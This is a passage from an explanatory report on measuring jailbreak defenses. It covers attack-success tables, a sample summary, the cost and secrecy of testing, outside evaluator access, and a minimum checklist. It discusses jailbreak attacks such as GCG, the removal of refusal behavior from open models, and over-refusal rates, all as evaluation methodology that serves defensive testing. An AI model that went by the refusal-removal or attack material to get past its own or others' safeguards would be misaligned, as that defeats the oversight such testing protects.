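| Component on the older model | −8 points | −13.1 to −2.9 |
| Component on the stronger model | −6 points | −10.0 to −2.0 |
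| Sham on the stronger model | −3 points | −7.2 to +1.2 |
| Component against the sham | −3 points | −6.9 to +0.9 |
| Interaction of component and model | +2 points | −4.5 to +8.5 |

The team's summary might then read:

> The new package lowered attack success from 40% to 14%, mostly because of the stronger model. On that model, the safety component lowered attack success by 6 points (95% interval, 2 to 10) and raised refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 6%. With the component, the model used two and a half times as many tokens. We could not establish that our policy works better than an equally long spelling guide. We tested two models from one developer, in English, and did not measure whether successful attacks on the stronger model do more harm.

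This result is less impressive than the original claim, but a developer who already has the stronger model can use it to weigh a 6-point drop in attack success against the extra tokens and refusals. With the component added, about one fewer attack succeeds for every 17 attempted against the stronger model (1 / 0.06). The team can also plan its next test, which would need about 1,400 prompts to settle whether the policy beats the sham if the true difference is 3 points.

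The specimen supports the second of the four claims in the first table. It supports the first only in part, because the harm per successful jailbreak is unknown. The third claim remains unresolved. The component helped on both models, but two models from one developer are weak evidence for the fourth claim.

### Cost, secrecy and access

The full set of tests may be too much for a small team. In the specimen, the harmful prompts take 2,000 single tries instead of the 800 needed to compare the old system with the new one, and the ten-try tests add more. The burden is greater for computationally demanding attacks like GCG, which a team can reasonably run on a smaller sample. But building the missing combinations takes little work, because the team already has both models and the component. A team that still can't test them can make the narrower claim about the package, which needs no further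 tests of attack success.

Companies have reason to keep some details secret. A published attack may work on other products, and a published prompt may end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) still released its attack prompts and the outcome for each harmful behavior, on the grounds that nobody could reproduce or audit the measurements without them.

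Most of the checklist does not require that much openness. A company can publish the specimen's two tables without revealing any of its attacks or policy, and it can rely on outside evaluators for the rest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an ideal arrangement in which evaluators cannot directly access a system's parameters and developers do not know exactly which tests the evaluators run. This protects the company's model and keeps the company from tuning its defense to the test. Evaluators would still need permission to switch components on and off, because they can measure only the total effect if they have access only to the finished product.

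The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders who study commercial models usually can't obtain a version without safety training or turn off the provider's filters. This is less of a problem when testing an added component, such as a new filter, because the control is the same model without that component. The model's built-in safeguards can stay on in both conditions, provided the tester records what they block.

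Measuring the built-in safeguards themselves requires an undefended model, for which outsiders have several partial substitutes. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares models of the same lineage with and without their refusal behavior, because unrelated models also differ in size, design and training data. This works for open models, whose parameters anyone can change, but removing refusals may alter other abilities, so both versions need capability tests.

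Another option is to test on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Nikolić and colleagues added the refusals themselves, so they could measure undefended performance exactly. A single instruction made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of a set of mathematics questions. Outsiders can use this method to test the side effects of a guardrail or an attack without handling anything dangerous. The results may not apply to refusals that a company has trained into a model more thoroughly.

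FAR.AI's chemistry comparison used a third substitute, questions about hazardous knowledge that were mild enough not to trigger a refusal. The answers give a rough idea of what a model could reveal if its safeguards failed. None of these methods replaces testing the model without its safeguards, so FAR.AI also asks companies to give government AI security institutes access to such models under strict security. Until an outsider has that access, only the company can run those tests, and a claim about its built-in safeguards should rest on tests it has published.

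Even a complete report describes the defense only as it was when tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers have made their safeguards harder to bypass, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate and that some safeguards are less proven in real use than others. The report should therefore list the dates of testing and the events that would prompt a new test, such as a change of model or a newly published attack.

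### A minimum version

A team with little time could cut the proposal down to five items:

1. List everything that changed between the two systems, including the computation per request.
2. Test the new model without the safety component, using the same prompts, judge and number of tries.
3. Count refusals, usable harmful help and failed attempts separately, and report over-refusal for each system.
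4. Give an interval for the component's effect.
5. Name the models, attacks and languages tested, and limit the claim to them.

The second item helps most in separating safety gains from capability gains, and the invented team could have provided it by running just one more system on 400 prompts.
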